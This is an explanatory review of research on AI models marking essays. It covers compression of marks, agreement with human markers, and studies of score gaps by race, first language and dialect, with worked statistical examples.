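Corsi and colleagues measured 33 properties of each assignment, including its length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and rate of errors. The models' averaged marks correlated reliably with 20 of these properties, and the human marks with five. Averaging strengthens correlations by removing random variation, but the contrast also held for each model separately. Together with the university, these properties explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 11% of the variation in the human marks.

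Noise in the human marks weakens their correlations with every other measure, including sentence length, so a fair comparison needs to allow for it. If only 47% of the variation in human marks reflected anything two markers would agree on, the pessimistic end of the published range, the 11% would rise to about 24%, still below the figures for all three models. People and models both gave higher marks to longer, denser work with richer vocabulary. The models also rewarded complex sentences, which had no detectable relationship with the human marks.

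Complex sentences can be relevant to an essay's quality, and a correlation doesn't show that the models respond to them directly. The pattern also varied by university. At Nottingham, only 14 of the 33 properties correlated more strongly with the machine marks than with the human ones.

### Whether AI marks higher or lower than people

The models in the psychology study marked lower than people on average, by between 0.8 and 4.2 marks depending on the model and university. This seems to contradict the Times Higher Education headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, published in August 2026, two months before the study.

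The research behind the headline is *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays chosen to cover a wide range of marks. Each model marked under four conditions. In the first, it had only the essay and the rubric. In the second, it had the same material but marked the essays one after another in a single chat. The other two added human marks as examples, in one case with the markers' written feedback.

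The average human mark was 66.1. Both models marked about seven points higher than this in the single-chat condition, and two to five points higher when given example marks. In the simplest condition, the closest to what Corsi and colleagues did, GPT-5.1 marked 3.6 points lower than people and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The models marked higher than people in most conditions, but the direction depended on how the researchers presented the essays. Kay and colleagues suspect that the models' marking became more generous over a long chat, but this remains a guess, because they gave the essays in the same order every time and didn't analyse the effect of position.

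The average also means little for a simpler reason. A model that compresses marks pulls them towards a central value, so it looks harsh if that value is below the class average and generous if it is above. In the psychology study, the models' marks centred on about 61, and the human average was a couple of marks higher. In the single-chat condition, ChatGPT's marks centred on about 73, well above the human average of 66. Kay and colleagues found compression under all four conditions, and it was worst in the single chat. Across their conditions, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 16 marks too many and one with 80 about 13 too few, so the average could mislead a student with a strong essay.

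Times Higher Education also mentioned a 40-mark difference between the AI and human grades for one essay. That was the largest gap on a single criterion, organisation. Overall marks differed by up to 24.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The GCSE and psychology studies differ most obviously in their mark schemes. One of Medly's maths questions is to find the highest common factor of 84 and 126, with one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. A two-mark question leaves hardly any room for compression. University rubrics tend to separate the grades with words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding", which Kay and colleagues suspect the models can't tell apart.

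In a Belgian experiment reported in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) used a model to mark 1,752 handwritten scripts from a maths entrance exam for engineering students. They broke each question into explicit criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. The model decided only whether an answer met each criterion, and an ordinary program added up the points. In their example, an eight-point trigonometry question has five criteria, and a student who forgets the negative square root loses the two points for that case and keeps the other six.

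Gemini 3.8 Flash's totals correlated with the human graders' at 0.92 to 0.97, with slopes between 0.92 and 1.00, so it practically didn't compress the range of marks. A smaller open-weight model, GLM 5.3 Flash, was less reliable. It gave calculus scripts nearly five points too many out of 50, partly because it accepted steps that only resembled the right formula. When the researchers checked the largest disagreements, they found that some were human errors, such as a grader clicking "100% correct" on a blank answer because the option was next to "question not answered". Students had reported the errors that lowered their marks but not the ones that raised them.

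In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) at University College London gave models a formal mark scheme and answers to 18 undergraduate questions. Slopes for most models from 2024 and early 2025 were between 0.1 and 0.3, about as bad as in the psychology study. For four newer models they were between 0.69 and 0.96. But the older models marked three answers to a question together, while the newer ones marked each answer alone. Marking in batches may have squeezed the scores together, as marking in one long chat seems to have done with the bioscience essays. ChatGPT also wrote most of the answers, which may be easier or harder to mark than students' work.

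When Donaldson and colleagues had the older models mark without the scheme, GPT-4o and o3-mini were less accurate than with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 were slightly more accurate. A model that can solve the problem can check an answer against its own solution, even without a scheme. Part of the success in maths and physics may therefore come from the subject rather than from how the marks are laid out. Even the newer models had more trouble marking flawed handwritten solutions than perfect ones, and essay marking consists mostly of deciding how much credit partly correct arguments deserve.

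None of this explains the GCSE English result, because Medly's 40-mark story is a long piece of writing and its mark scheme describes levels of quality much as a university rubric does. For that result, the more important differences may be statistical.

Fox and colleagues sampled answers from the whole range of attainment, while most university marks fall within a fairly narrow band. A narrower range by itself lowers agreement. If markers' errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks and the work itself varies with a standard deviation of 15, two markers will correlate at $15^2/(15^2+5^2)$, or 0.90. If the work varies by only 7, they will correlate at 0.66. But Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread of the three universities and the lowest agreement, so the range of marks can't fully explain the results. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of grades accounted for only about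 an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or the lecturers' marking must differ in some other way, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

The two teams also calculated agreement differently. Fox and colleagues calculated QWK separately for each question, so that all the answers compared had the same task and mark scheme, and then averaged the results. Corsi and colleagues pooled all the assignments from each university, even though they came from different modules (50 across the three universities). If lecturers on one module mark more strictly than those on another, a model without that information will agree with them less. The very high Belgian correlations are for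 whole exams, in which marking errors on separate criteria partly cancel out.

Double marking may matter most. Two GCSE examiners reached a QWK of 0.65 in English, and the best model result at Cambridge was 0.62. If Cambridge's psychology lecturers agree with each other no better than GCSE examiners do, the models there came close to the human benchmark, and the two papers could draw opposite conclusions from similar scores. Having a second lecturer mark the 761 assignments without seeing the first mark would largely settle this. The 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan would probably still fall short of the human benchmark unless the lecturers there agree very poorly with each other.

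Nor does a QWK of 0.75 rule out compression in GCSE English. When two markers give the same average mark, QWK depends on their correlation $r$ and on the ratio $s$ of their spreads:

$$\text{QWK} \approx \frac{2rs}{1+s^2}$$

A model whose marks correlated with an examiner's at 0.80 but were only 70% as spread out would get a QWK of about 0.75. If the examiner marked two essays 20 marks apart, the model would put them about 11 apart on average. Fox and colleagues report how harsh each model was on average, but not how its errors differed between weak and strong essays.

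There is already a good case for using a model as a second marker for maths and science answers with explicit mark schemes. For long essays, the case depends on local conditions that nobody can yet predict. A university considering one for essays should first test the model on its own assignments that two people have already marked, and repeat the test when the model changes.

### Asking which of two scripts is better

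Comparative judgement avoids marks altogether. A judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and after many such choices a statistical model places all the scripts on one scale. In the usual version, if scripts A and B have positions $a$ and $b$, the chance that a judge prefers A is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

so a script one unit ahead wins about 73% of the time and a script three units ahead about 95%. Since the judge never gives a number, there is no middle mark to retreat to.

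The British company No More Marking, which sells schools assessments in which judges choose the better of two pieces of work, began using AI judges alongside human ones in 2025. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reports that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that the AI agrees with people 82% to 83% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), because chance agreement would be 50% here but gives a QWK of 0. Both figures also depend on how many of the pairs have an obvious winner. If both came from similar pairs, the AI can replace a human judge nearly as well as another human can.

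The company's AI judges also agree with each other more than people do, which raises its reliability statistics. The psychology study gives a reason to discount this agreement, since its three models agreed most with each other where they matched the lecturers least. Christodoulou and Wheadon accept that consistency doesn't make the results valid, and they offer two further checks. The AI's results for the same children correlate from one session to the next about as well as human judges' results do, and in Australian schools the AI's scores rose with age, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research predicts. Both checks are useful, but a judge that relied on features such as length and spelling might pass them, because these also improve with age and a child who writes long essays in one session will probably do so in the next.

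Christodoulou also reads the scripts on which human and AI judges disagree most, and attributes most of those disagreements to people pressing the wrong button, as in Belgium, or being misled by bad handwriting. Christodoulou has tried to think of a way to trick the AI judges into rewarding poor writing and hasn't found one. A stronger test would give the judges pairs in which the longer or more ornate script is plainly worse. The company still includes human judgements in its assessments, so it can keep checking whether the AI's decisions have moved away from those of teachers.

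## Essay scores for pupils of different backgrounds and first languages

Most studies of how well models mark don't record the writers' backgrounds. American researchers can compare groups of pupils because two large collections of school essays, PERSUADE 2.0 and ASAP 2.0, give the writer's race, sex, family income and status as an English learner for most essays. Many of the results come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and has since replaced. These results no longer measure a current product, but they show how easily a gap in scores can be misread.

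### Race and income in American school essays

For *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), two ETS researchers had GPT-4o mark 13,121 PERSUADE essays from grades 8 to 12. They gave it the human markers' six-point scoring guide, but no marked examples or information about the pupils. The Hechinger Report, which saw a draft, says that GPT-4o's average mark was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the human markers. GPT-4o marked White, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 lower than the human markers did, and Asian American pupils about 1.1 lower. The researchers thought the larger gap for Asian American pupils was too big to ignore, but could not explain it.

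Score compression, where a model's marks span a narrower range than human marks, might explain the extra penalty of about a quarter of a mark for Asian American pupils. People gave 732 essays the top mark of 6, while GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American pupils had the highest human average, 4.3. If GPT-4o's marks rose by only 0.6 for each extra human mark, any group averaging 4.3 would lose about a quarter of a mark more than a group averaging 3.7, regardless of race. The reported averages don't show how steeply GPT-4o's marks rose, so testing this explanation would require comparing pupils with the same human score.

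Some older engines instead gave certain groups higher marks than human markers did. ETS's e-rater tended to overmark TOEFL essays by test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because some had memorised well-structured paragraphs that human markers could see were off-topic. An experimental engine built on BERT in 2021 also gave Asian Americans' reading-comprehension answers higher marks than human markers did.

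Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o more help by including in the prompt an example essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive that score. On about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays, the model's average for Asian and Pacific Islander pupils did not differ significantly from the human average, and the differences for the other groups were small or negligible. GPT-4o still used a narrower range of marks than the human raters and gave no essay a 6.

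The same study, from the education research firm The Learning Agency, compared the groups' average scores. Asian and Pacific Islander pupils scored 0.71 standard deviations above Black pupils. The gap was about 0.38 by family income and 0.34 by English-learner status. Burleigh and colleagues treated gaps under 0.5 as too small to matter in practice and concluded that bias was minimal. But the size of a gap between group averages can't show whether the scoring is fair, because the groups' essays may differ in quality. Human markers had also scored Black pupils lower than Asian pupils. As a next step, Burleigh and colleagues suggest comparing pupils whose work is equally good.

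Kwako and Ormerod, who both work for Cambium, the company behind the Texas engine, had already done this with an older model. For *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024), they trained the language model XLNet to score PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Among pupils with the same human score, the model scored Black pupils 0.07 standard deviations lower than White pupils. That is equivalent to about one Black pupil in 13 getting one mark less on the six-point scale. The gaps for English learners and for pupils from poor families were slightly larger, at 0.10, but not statistically significant.

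Luck in the human marks may explain these gaps. At equal human scores, even a perfectly accurate scorer would give the weaker group slightly less, by

$$(1-r)\times(\text{difference between the groups' average marks})$$

where $r$ is the share of the variation in human marks that isn't random error. In the part of PERSUADE used for *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026), White pupils averaged 3.10 and Black pupils 2.58, about half a standard deviation apart. Two human markers agreed on PERSUADE at 0.745, so $r$ is probably between that and 0.85, the value for an average of two marks. Luck alone would then produce a gap of 0.07 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is enough to account for everything Kwako and Ormerod found. Small as it is for one pupil, a gap of this size would still change some results if a state used the scores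 to decide who graduates.

### English learners and first languages

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 mark 541 essays that children in grades 3 and 4 wrote about national parks or crabs. About 40% of the children were English learners. The study compared the models with the current version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), which combines more than 800 features with deep learning.

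All four scorers agreed less with the human marker on English learners' essays than on other pupils'. PEG's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.69 for English learners and 0.80 for other pupils, and GPT-4o's was 0.67 and 0.74. A narrower range of marks among English learners could cause some of this difference. PEG's errors were also larger for English learners, by about 0.7 of a point on a scale from 6 to 30, but this gap was no longer significant once Huang and Wilson controlled for the human score.

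The language models showed the opposite pattern. Their overall errors were no larger for English learners, but when human scores were equal, English-learner status explained an extra 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the models' errors. This was statistically significant and PEG's 0.6% was not, but the figures are too close to show that PEG was fairer. With 40% of the pupils in one group, 1% of the variation corresponds to a gap of roughly a fifth of the errors' standard deviation, or about 0.6 of a point out of 24 if the standard deviation is three points. Two trained people gave totals more than a point apart on 37% of the essays they both marked, so a single pupil would hardly notice the gap. The measure uses only the size of errors, so it doesn't show whether English learners got too many marks or too few.

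The largest gap at equal human scores is among adult learners of English. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 marked essays, to score 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. ETS had marked every essay in half-point steps up to 5 but released only whether the mark was low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

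Within every band, the model gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher scores than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap changed the band of some essays near the boundaries. The model moved 48% of Japanese speakers' high-band essays down to medium, but only 14% of German speakers'. It moved half of the European group's low-band essays up to medium, compared with a third of the East Asian group's. Hindi speakers did nearly as well as French speakers, Italian speakers scored about average and Arabic speakers did about as badly as Chinese speakers, so the pattern isn't simply regional.

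Gayed checked whether the model favoured speakers of the languages that were more common in its fine-tuning data. The data included 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model undermarked the Korean speakers and overmarked the Spanish speakers. It also undermarked Chinese speakers, who wrote the most training essays. The number of essays is therefore an unlikely cause, but the check doesn't test whether the human marks on those essays were fair.

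Gayed's two remaining explanations are that the model may respond to features of a first language that the scoring guide doesn't count, and that the three bands may be too coarse. About 43% of the European group's essays were in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian group's, so European essays within a band were probably somewhat better on average. A rough calculation from the published band shares shows how much this could matter, assuming each region's scores follow a bell curve and $r$ is 0.75.

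| Band | Gap found | Gap expected from coarse bands | Gap expected from coarse bands and luck in the human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

On these assumptions, even an entirely fair scorer would show more than half of the gap in every band. The remaining gap of about a tenth of a point would be equivalent to one essay in five getting half a point less, which would matter to an applicant close to a boundary. The original half-point scores would show how much of the gap comes from the bands, but the public collection doesn't include them. Gayed's result also agrees with an earlier study of GPT-3.5, in which the fine-tuned model overmarked German speakers more than French, Spanish or Chinese speakers.

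### Whether models work out who wrote an essay

A model that isn't told a pupil's sex or first-language background might infer them from the writing. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess both for the writers of 5,592 PERSUADE essays and, in separate sessions, to mark the same essays.

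GPT-4o predicted the writer's sex for only 8% of the essays, and about 92% of those predictions were correct. It nearly always predicted language background and was right 82% of the time on average across the six essay topics. However, 90% of the writers were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the topics. GPT-4o did better only on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. Kwako and Ormerod found a similar pattern in XLNet, whose internal features identified English learners well on the distance-learning topic and poorly on nearly all the others.

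Race seems harder to infer. Badola and colleagues showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of essays, each by pupils of a single race, and asked the models to name the race. GPT-4 mostly answered Asian and GPT-4o mostly answered White, almost regardless of who had written the essays.

Yang and colleagues' main result is that bias was stronger where GPT-4o had correctly guessed the writer's language background. In those cases, its average error was 0.21 of a mark larger for non-native writers than for native ones. Where it had guessed wrongly or not at all, the error was 0.04 of a mark smaller for non-native writers. This could mean that GPT-4o recognises non-native writers and then marks their essays less accurately.

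But GPT-4o guesses correctly when a non-native writer's English reads as non-native or a native writer's reads as native, and its wrong guesses usually come from the reverse. If GPT-4o simply marked unidiomatic English less accurately, whoever wrote it, errors would be larger for non-native writers among the correct guesses and for native writers among the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found this pattern. The extra error also varied by topic, and the effect reversed for essays on mandatory extracurricular activities. The results are therefore good evidence that the way a text reads affects GPT-4o's accuracy, but weak evidence that GPT-4o infers whether the writer is a native speaker and marks accordingly.

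### Informal style, spelling and grammar

Researchers can test the effect of language more directly by rewriting an answer and marking it again. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, they wrote 20 answers each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made versions with grammar mistakes, informal language or non-native phrasing. They told Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open-weight models from 2024, to mark the content out of 10 and not to penalise style. The rewritten essays still received lower marks than the originals.

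| Change to the essay | Marks lost with Llama 3.3 | Marks lost with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

No version lost more than 0.4 of a mark on average in mathematics, and the losses in programming were close to zero. A model can check that $x=4$ is right however the pupil phrases the working. It has no such check for an essay, and slang may make an argument harder to follow or less precise. The researchers gave each question a human score, but nobody marked the rewritten essays without seeing the originals. Some of the lost marks could reflect changes in content, although a loss of nearly two marks out of ten is hard to explain that way.

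*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller effects on the marks of real pupils' essays. A program altered 5,875 essays from grades 7 to 10 by misspelling words, replacing words with Spanish ones such as "océano", or mixing English and Spanish in phrases such as "en la Earth". GPT-4o was told to ignore language errors, and its average mark usually changed only slightly. Misspelling had the largest effect, partly because the program could misspell any word but could replace only certain ones.

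The average changes were small, but the marks for some of the weakest essays changed a lot. After the program swapped in Spanish look-alike words, one essay fell from 45 out of 100 to zero and another rose from 15 to 60, changes that nearly cancel out in an average. Meng and colleagues had GPT-4o mark every original essay twice to see how much its marks ordinarily varied, and the altered essays' marks almost always varied more than that.

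A model can also mark grammar too severely when the scoring guide includes it. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had open-weight models mark three large sets of essays without first seeing marked examples. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked the grammar and conventions of 6,482 essays by English learners about one point out of five lower than people did. Its marks for cohesion were 0.12 points lower. On another set of essays, by American school pupils, its marks for overall quality were 0.05 points lower out of six when it had the full scoring guide.

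Kucia and colleagues suggest that the human markers made allowances for learners, while the models, which had no information about the writers, compared them with fluent native speakers. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, gave even lower marks, averaging about 1.5 points below the human ones across the six traits scored in the learners' essays. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so their figures provide little evidence about the systems most schools would now use.

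Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that GPT and Llama models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did. A model that is also strict about grammar may score a thin but grammatically correct essay too high and an English learner's well-developed essay too low.

### Labels on identical essays

Teachers sometimes describe a pupil to a chatbot to get more suitable feedback, which directly tells the model about the pupil's background. Burleigh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to pupils described as Black or White than to those described as Hispanic or whose race wasn't mentioned. Compression or differences in the work can't explain such a gap.

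The Learning Agency's *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* describes a larger experiment, which tested comments rather than scores. The researchers, Tan and Phalen, asked four models for feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays, first without describing the pupil and then with labels such as "female", "Hispanic" or "English language learner". They told Fox News that the models sometimes overpraised pupils labelled by race or disability and gave them less useful criticism, while English learners often got intensely negative feedback full of corrections. A teacher might reasonably want different feedback for an English learner, but a pupil's race seems no reason to change it. The newest of the four models was Llama 3.3, and Education Week (2026) notes that the study left out newer ones such as ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

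### Whose bias a gap shows

When a study compares a model's scores for essays that human markers scored equally, any prejudice in the human marks carries over into the comparison. Kwako and Ormerod therefore claim only that XLNet widened the gaps relative to those marks, and they accept that it may be fairer than the markers. Critics could reply that this reasoning excuses almost any gap, since nobody can prove that human marks are free of prejudice.

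The reason for a disagreement can sometimes show who was right. The people who marked down memorised, off-topic TOEFL paragraphs were applying the scoring guide properly, and e-rater was not. The disagreement over English learners' grammar is less clear. A generous human mark is a mistake if the score is meant to report accuracy against a fixed standard, but it may be right if the score is meant to show how a pupil is doing for their stage. The testing body has to decide what the score is for before anyone can say whether the model or the marker is biased.

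Kwako and Ormerod would prefer to compare pupils using a separate set of questions already known to be fair, but PERSUADE has no such questions, and they knew of no public collection that has them. Experiments that rewrite or label essays don't need human marks. They can show that slang or a racial label changes a score, but not how much of the gap between real groups comes from it. Dialect may also contribute to that gap, since language models judge speakers of African American English differently.

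### What reduces the gaps

Better prompts make models more accurate but not necessarily fairer. Huang and Wilson told GPT-4o to act as a marker familiar with children of the pupils' age and gave it five marked examples. This raised its agreement with human markers (QWK) from 0.46 to 0.72, but agreement remained lower for English learners.

Kucia and colleagues propose correcting the offset by having people mark a small sample of essays, measuring how far the model's marks are from theirs on average, and adding the difference to every mark the model gives. For grammar, five essays were usually enough to show that Llama 3.1 was too harsh. Detecting the much smaller offset in overall quality took 515 essays from one part of the collection and 1,460 from the other. The researchers didn't test the correction itself, and five essays may be enough to detect an offset but not to measure it accurately.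 Adding the same amount to every mark also leaves the gap between groups unchanged. A separate correction for each group could close the gap, but identical essays by pupils from different groups would then get different marks.

Badola and colleagues trained a small language model on 10,875 PERSUADE essays and found that it scored every racial group too high by about 0.15 standard deviations. They then had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write thousands of essays in the style of Asian, Black, Hispanic and other minority pupils, and added these to the training set in four versions. The average excess fell to between −0.01 and 0.06 standard deviations.

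| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| With GPT-4 essays, race guessed correctly | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, race guessed wrongly | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| With GPT-4o essays, race guessed correctly | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| With GPT-4o essays, race guessed wrongly | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

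The improvement was almost as large for White pupils, for whom the researchers had added no essays. It was also at least as large when the writing model had misjudged the race it was supposed to imitate. The extra essays therefore seem to have corrected a general leniency. They made the scores more accurate on average but did not narrow the gap between the most and least overmarked groups, which was only 0.03 before the change and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards.

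Training on real answers from the affected group is better supported by evidence, at least for fitted engines. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners* compares 21 test questions with different amounts of training data. The researchers found no bias against English learners on questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from them, but had concerns about questions with only about 200. Gayed's model was trained on at most 83 essays from speakers of any one of the 11 languages, so its gaps may be a poor guide to the results with a thousand per language.

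## Judging speakers by dialect and accent

Informal language and non-native phrasing lowered essay marks even when researchers told the model not to penalise style. Penalising dialect is a more serious problem, because its speakers are following the dialect's own rules rather than making mistakes. For example, "he be working" in African American English (AAE) means that he works regularly. More than 30 million people speak AAE, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). In recorded speech, accent, loudness and tone of voice could also affect a score.

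### The matched guise method

Sociolinguists measure attitudes to a dialect with the matched guise test, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 1960. As *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes it, people listen to two recordings of the same passage in different accents, or "guises", and answer questions about the speakers. Since the words are the same, any consistent difference in the answers comes from how the speakers sound. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) recounts a 1999 experiment that applied the idea to real decisions. One person phoned the same landlords in three dialects, and in mostly white areas got far fewer appointments when speaking AAE or Chicano English.

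Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the test to language models by replacing the recordings with text, which makes it a counterfactual test in which the cue is dialect. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to continuations such as "lazy" or "intelligent". Other prompts were about the person's job.

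For a trait or job $x$, the score is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the prompt containing the AAE version of tweet $i$, $s_i$ is the same prompt with the standard version, and $n$ is the number of pairs. A positive score means that the model associates $x$ more with AAE than with standard English, and a negative score means the reverse.

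Suppose there are only two pairs and the job is "professor". In the first pair, the model gives "professor" a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version and 0.004 after the standard one, so the log ratio is log 0.5, or −0.693. In the second pair, both probabilities are 0.003, so the log ratio is 0. The average is −0.347. Since $e^{-0.347}$ is about 0.71, "professor" is typically 29% less probable after AAE.

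Hofmann and colleagues scored how strongly four models from 2022 or earlier (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3.5) associated 84 occupations with African American English (AAE). The average score was −0.046, which means a typical job was only about 4% less probable after AAE. The jobs least associated with AAE included professor, psychologist and economist, and those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. Among the 65 jobs that had survey ratings of prestige, on a scale from 1 to 9, a job whose score was 0.1 higher had a prestige rating about 0.8 lower on average.

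GPT-3.5, the newest of the four models, was the only one for which the link with prestige was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers couldn't run this analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface didn't provide all the probabilities. The job results therefore describe models that few employers would use now. They are also based on tweets about subjects such as bad dreams, which contain no evidence of anyone's fitness for a job.

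GPT-4's top associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the prompts named Black people, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when the prompts quoted African American English. Training GPT-3.5 on human feedback seems to have improved its associations with Black people when they were named, but had no clear effect on its associations with the dialect.

Abdullah and Orji showed that small log ratios need a baseline. They ran a matched guise test about housing on ten open-weight models. When they replaced the dialect difference with a trivial one, such as liking red or liking blue, the scores were still above zero, and the scores for dialect were only modestly larger. Some opposites also rose together. Both "dirty" and "clean", for example, became more probable descriptions of a roommate after AAE. A high score for one insult can therefore partly reflect a general rise in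 the probability of adjectives. On average, though, negative words for a roommate became more probable after AAE and positive ones less probable. Hofmann and colleagues' prestige result is less vulnerable to this problem, because a general shift would move all the jobs in the same direction.

### Newer models and direct judgements

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked models for yes-or-no judgements instead of measuring probabilities. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read 15 short self-introductions in standard English and in African American English (AAE). All 19 judged the AAE writers hireable less often, by an average of about 30 percentage points, though the gap was not statistically significant for five of the models.

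The gap for real applicants could be quite different, because Törnberg produced the AAE versions by adding features from a linguistic inventory and used only 15 texts. Many AAE speakers also switch to standard English in formal writing. Some employers may reasonably want standard English from someone who will write to customers, but for a warehouse job, dialect would be irrelevant to the skills being assessed.

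The same models rated applicants with Black names hireable about 3 points more often than applicants with White names. An employer who tested a system only by swapping names could conclude that it favours Black applicants, even if it marks down those who write in AAE.

The preference for standard English might come partly from reward models, which score a language model's replies during training so that it learns to write higher-scoring ones. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*. When a program used rules to rewrite prompts and replies in African American English (AAE), the reward models agreed with the original human preferences 4 percentage points less often on average. All 17 also gave the mainstream versions higher scores than the AAE ones.

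This second result may be due more to the rewriting than to the dialect. AAE speakers had rated text from one of the rewriting tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant preference. But those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, unlike the text that reward models normally score.

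*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides some support from real AAE. In its tests on tweets split in two, six open-weight models preferred a standard English ending even when the beginning was in AAE. However, Gemini wrote the standard versions, and machine-written text may simply be more predictable to other models. Both studies concern what models prefer to write or reward, which is at most indirect evidence of how they score people.

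### Scoring two candidates side by side

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested how ten models choose between people when matching them to jobs. They gave the models the same passage in a regional dialect and in standard German, as samples from two writers, and asked which writer should visit which stall at a career fair. One stall might be hiring farmworkers and the other psychiatrists. The models tended to send the dialect writer to the job that needed less education.

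Prejudice against dialects therefore isn't limited to those associated with race. But Hofmann and colleagues found that a general dislike of dialect could not fully explain their results for AAE. The career-fair question also made a tie unlikely, so even a slight leaning could decide which stall each writer visited.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the prompt format matters. Three models rated the two versions in each of the 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness, first in separate prompts and then together in one prompt. The paper reports the difference between the two versions' ratings as Cohen's $d$, here the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

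When the two versions were shown in separate prompts, all three models rated the standard versions as more articulate, with $d$ between 0.59 and 0.69. When they were shown side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes across the 12 traits rose by 52% on average, and the gaps also grew on most traits for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. Other Llama models had smaller side-by-side effects, so the increase may not occur in every model.

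Cohen's $d$ can rise simply because a model becomes more consistent, which makes the standard deviation smaller. But the average size of the differences also grew, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

The increase matters because a shortlist depends on who ranks higher, even if the margin is small. If the differences follow a bell curve, the standard version ranks higher in 73% of pairs with the same content when $d$ is 0.6, and in 82% when $d$ is 52% larger. Real candidates also differ in what they say, so dialect would mostly affect the ranking of those who are otherwise close. An employer who tests a model by having it score one text at a time, but then uses it to compare candidates directly, could still underestimate the bias considerably.

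Comparative judgement in schools has the same weakness, because the judge has to pick one of two scripts even when they are in different dialects and equally good. Anyone using a language model as the judge would need to test it for dialect bias on pairs of scripts, even if the same model had passed a test in which it marked each script separately.

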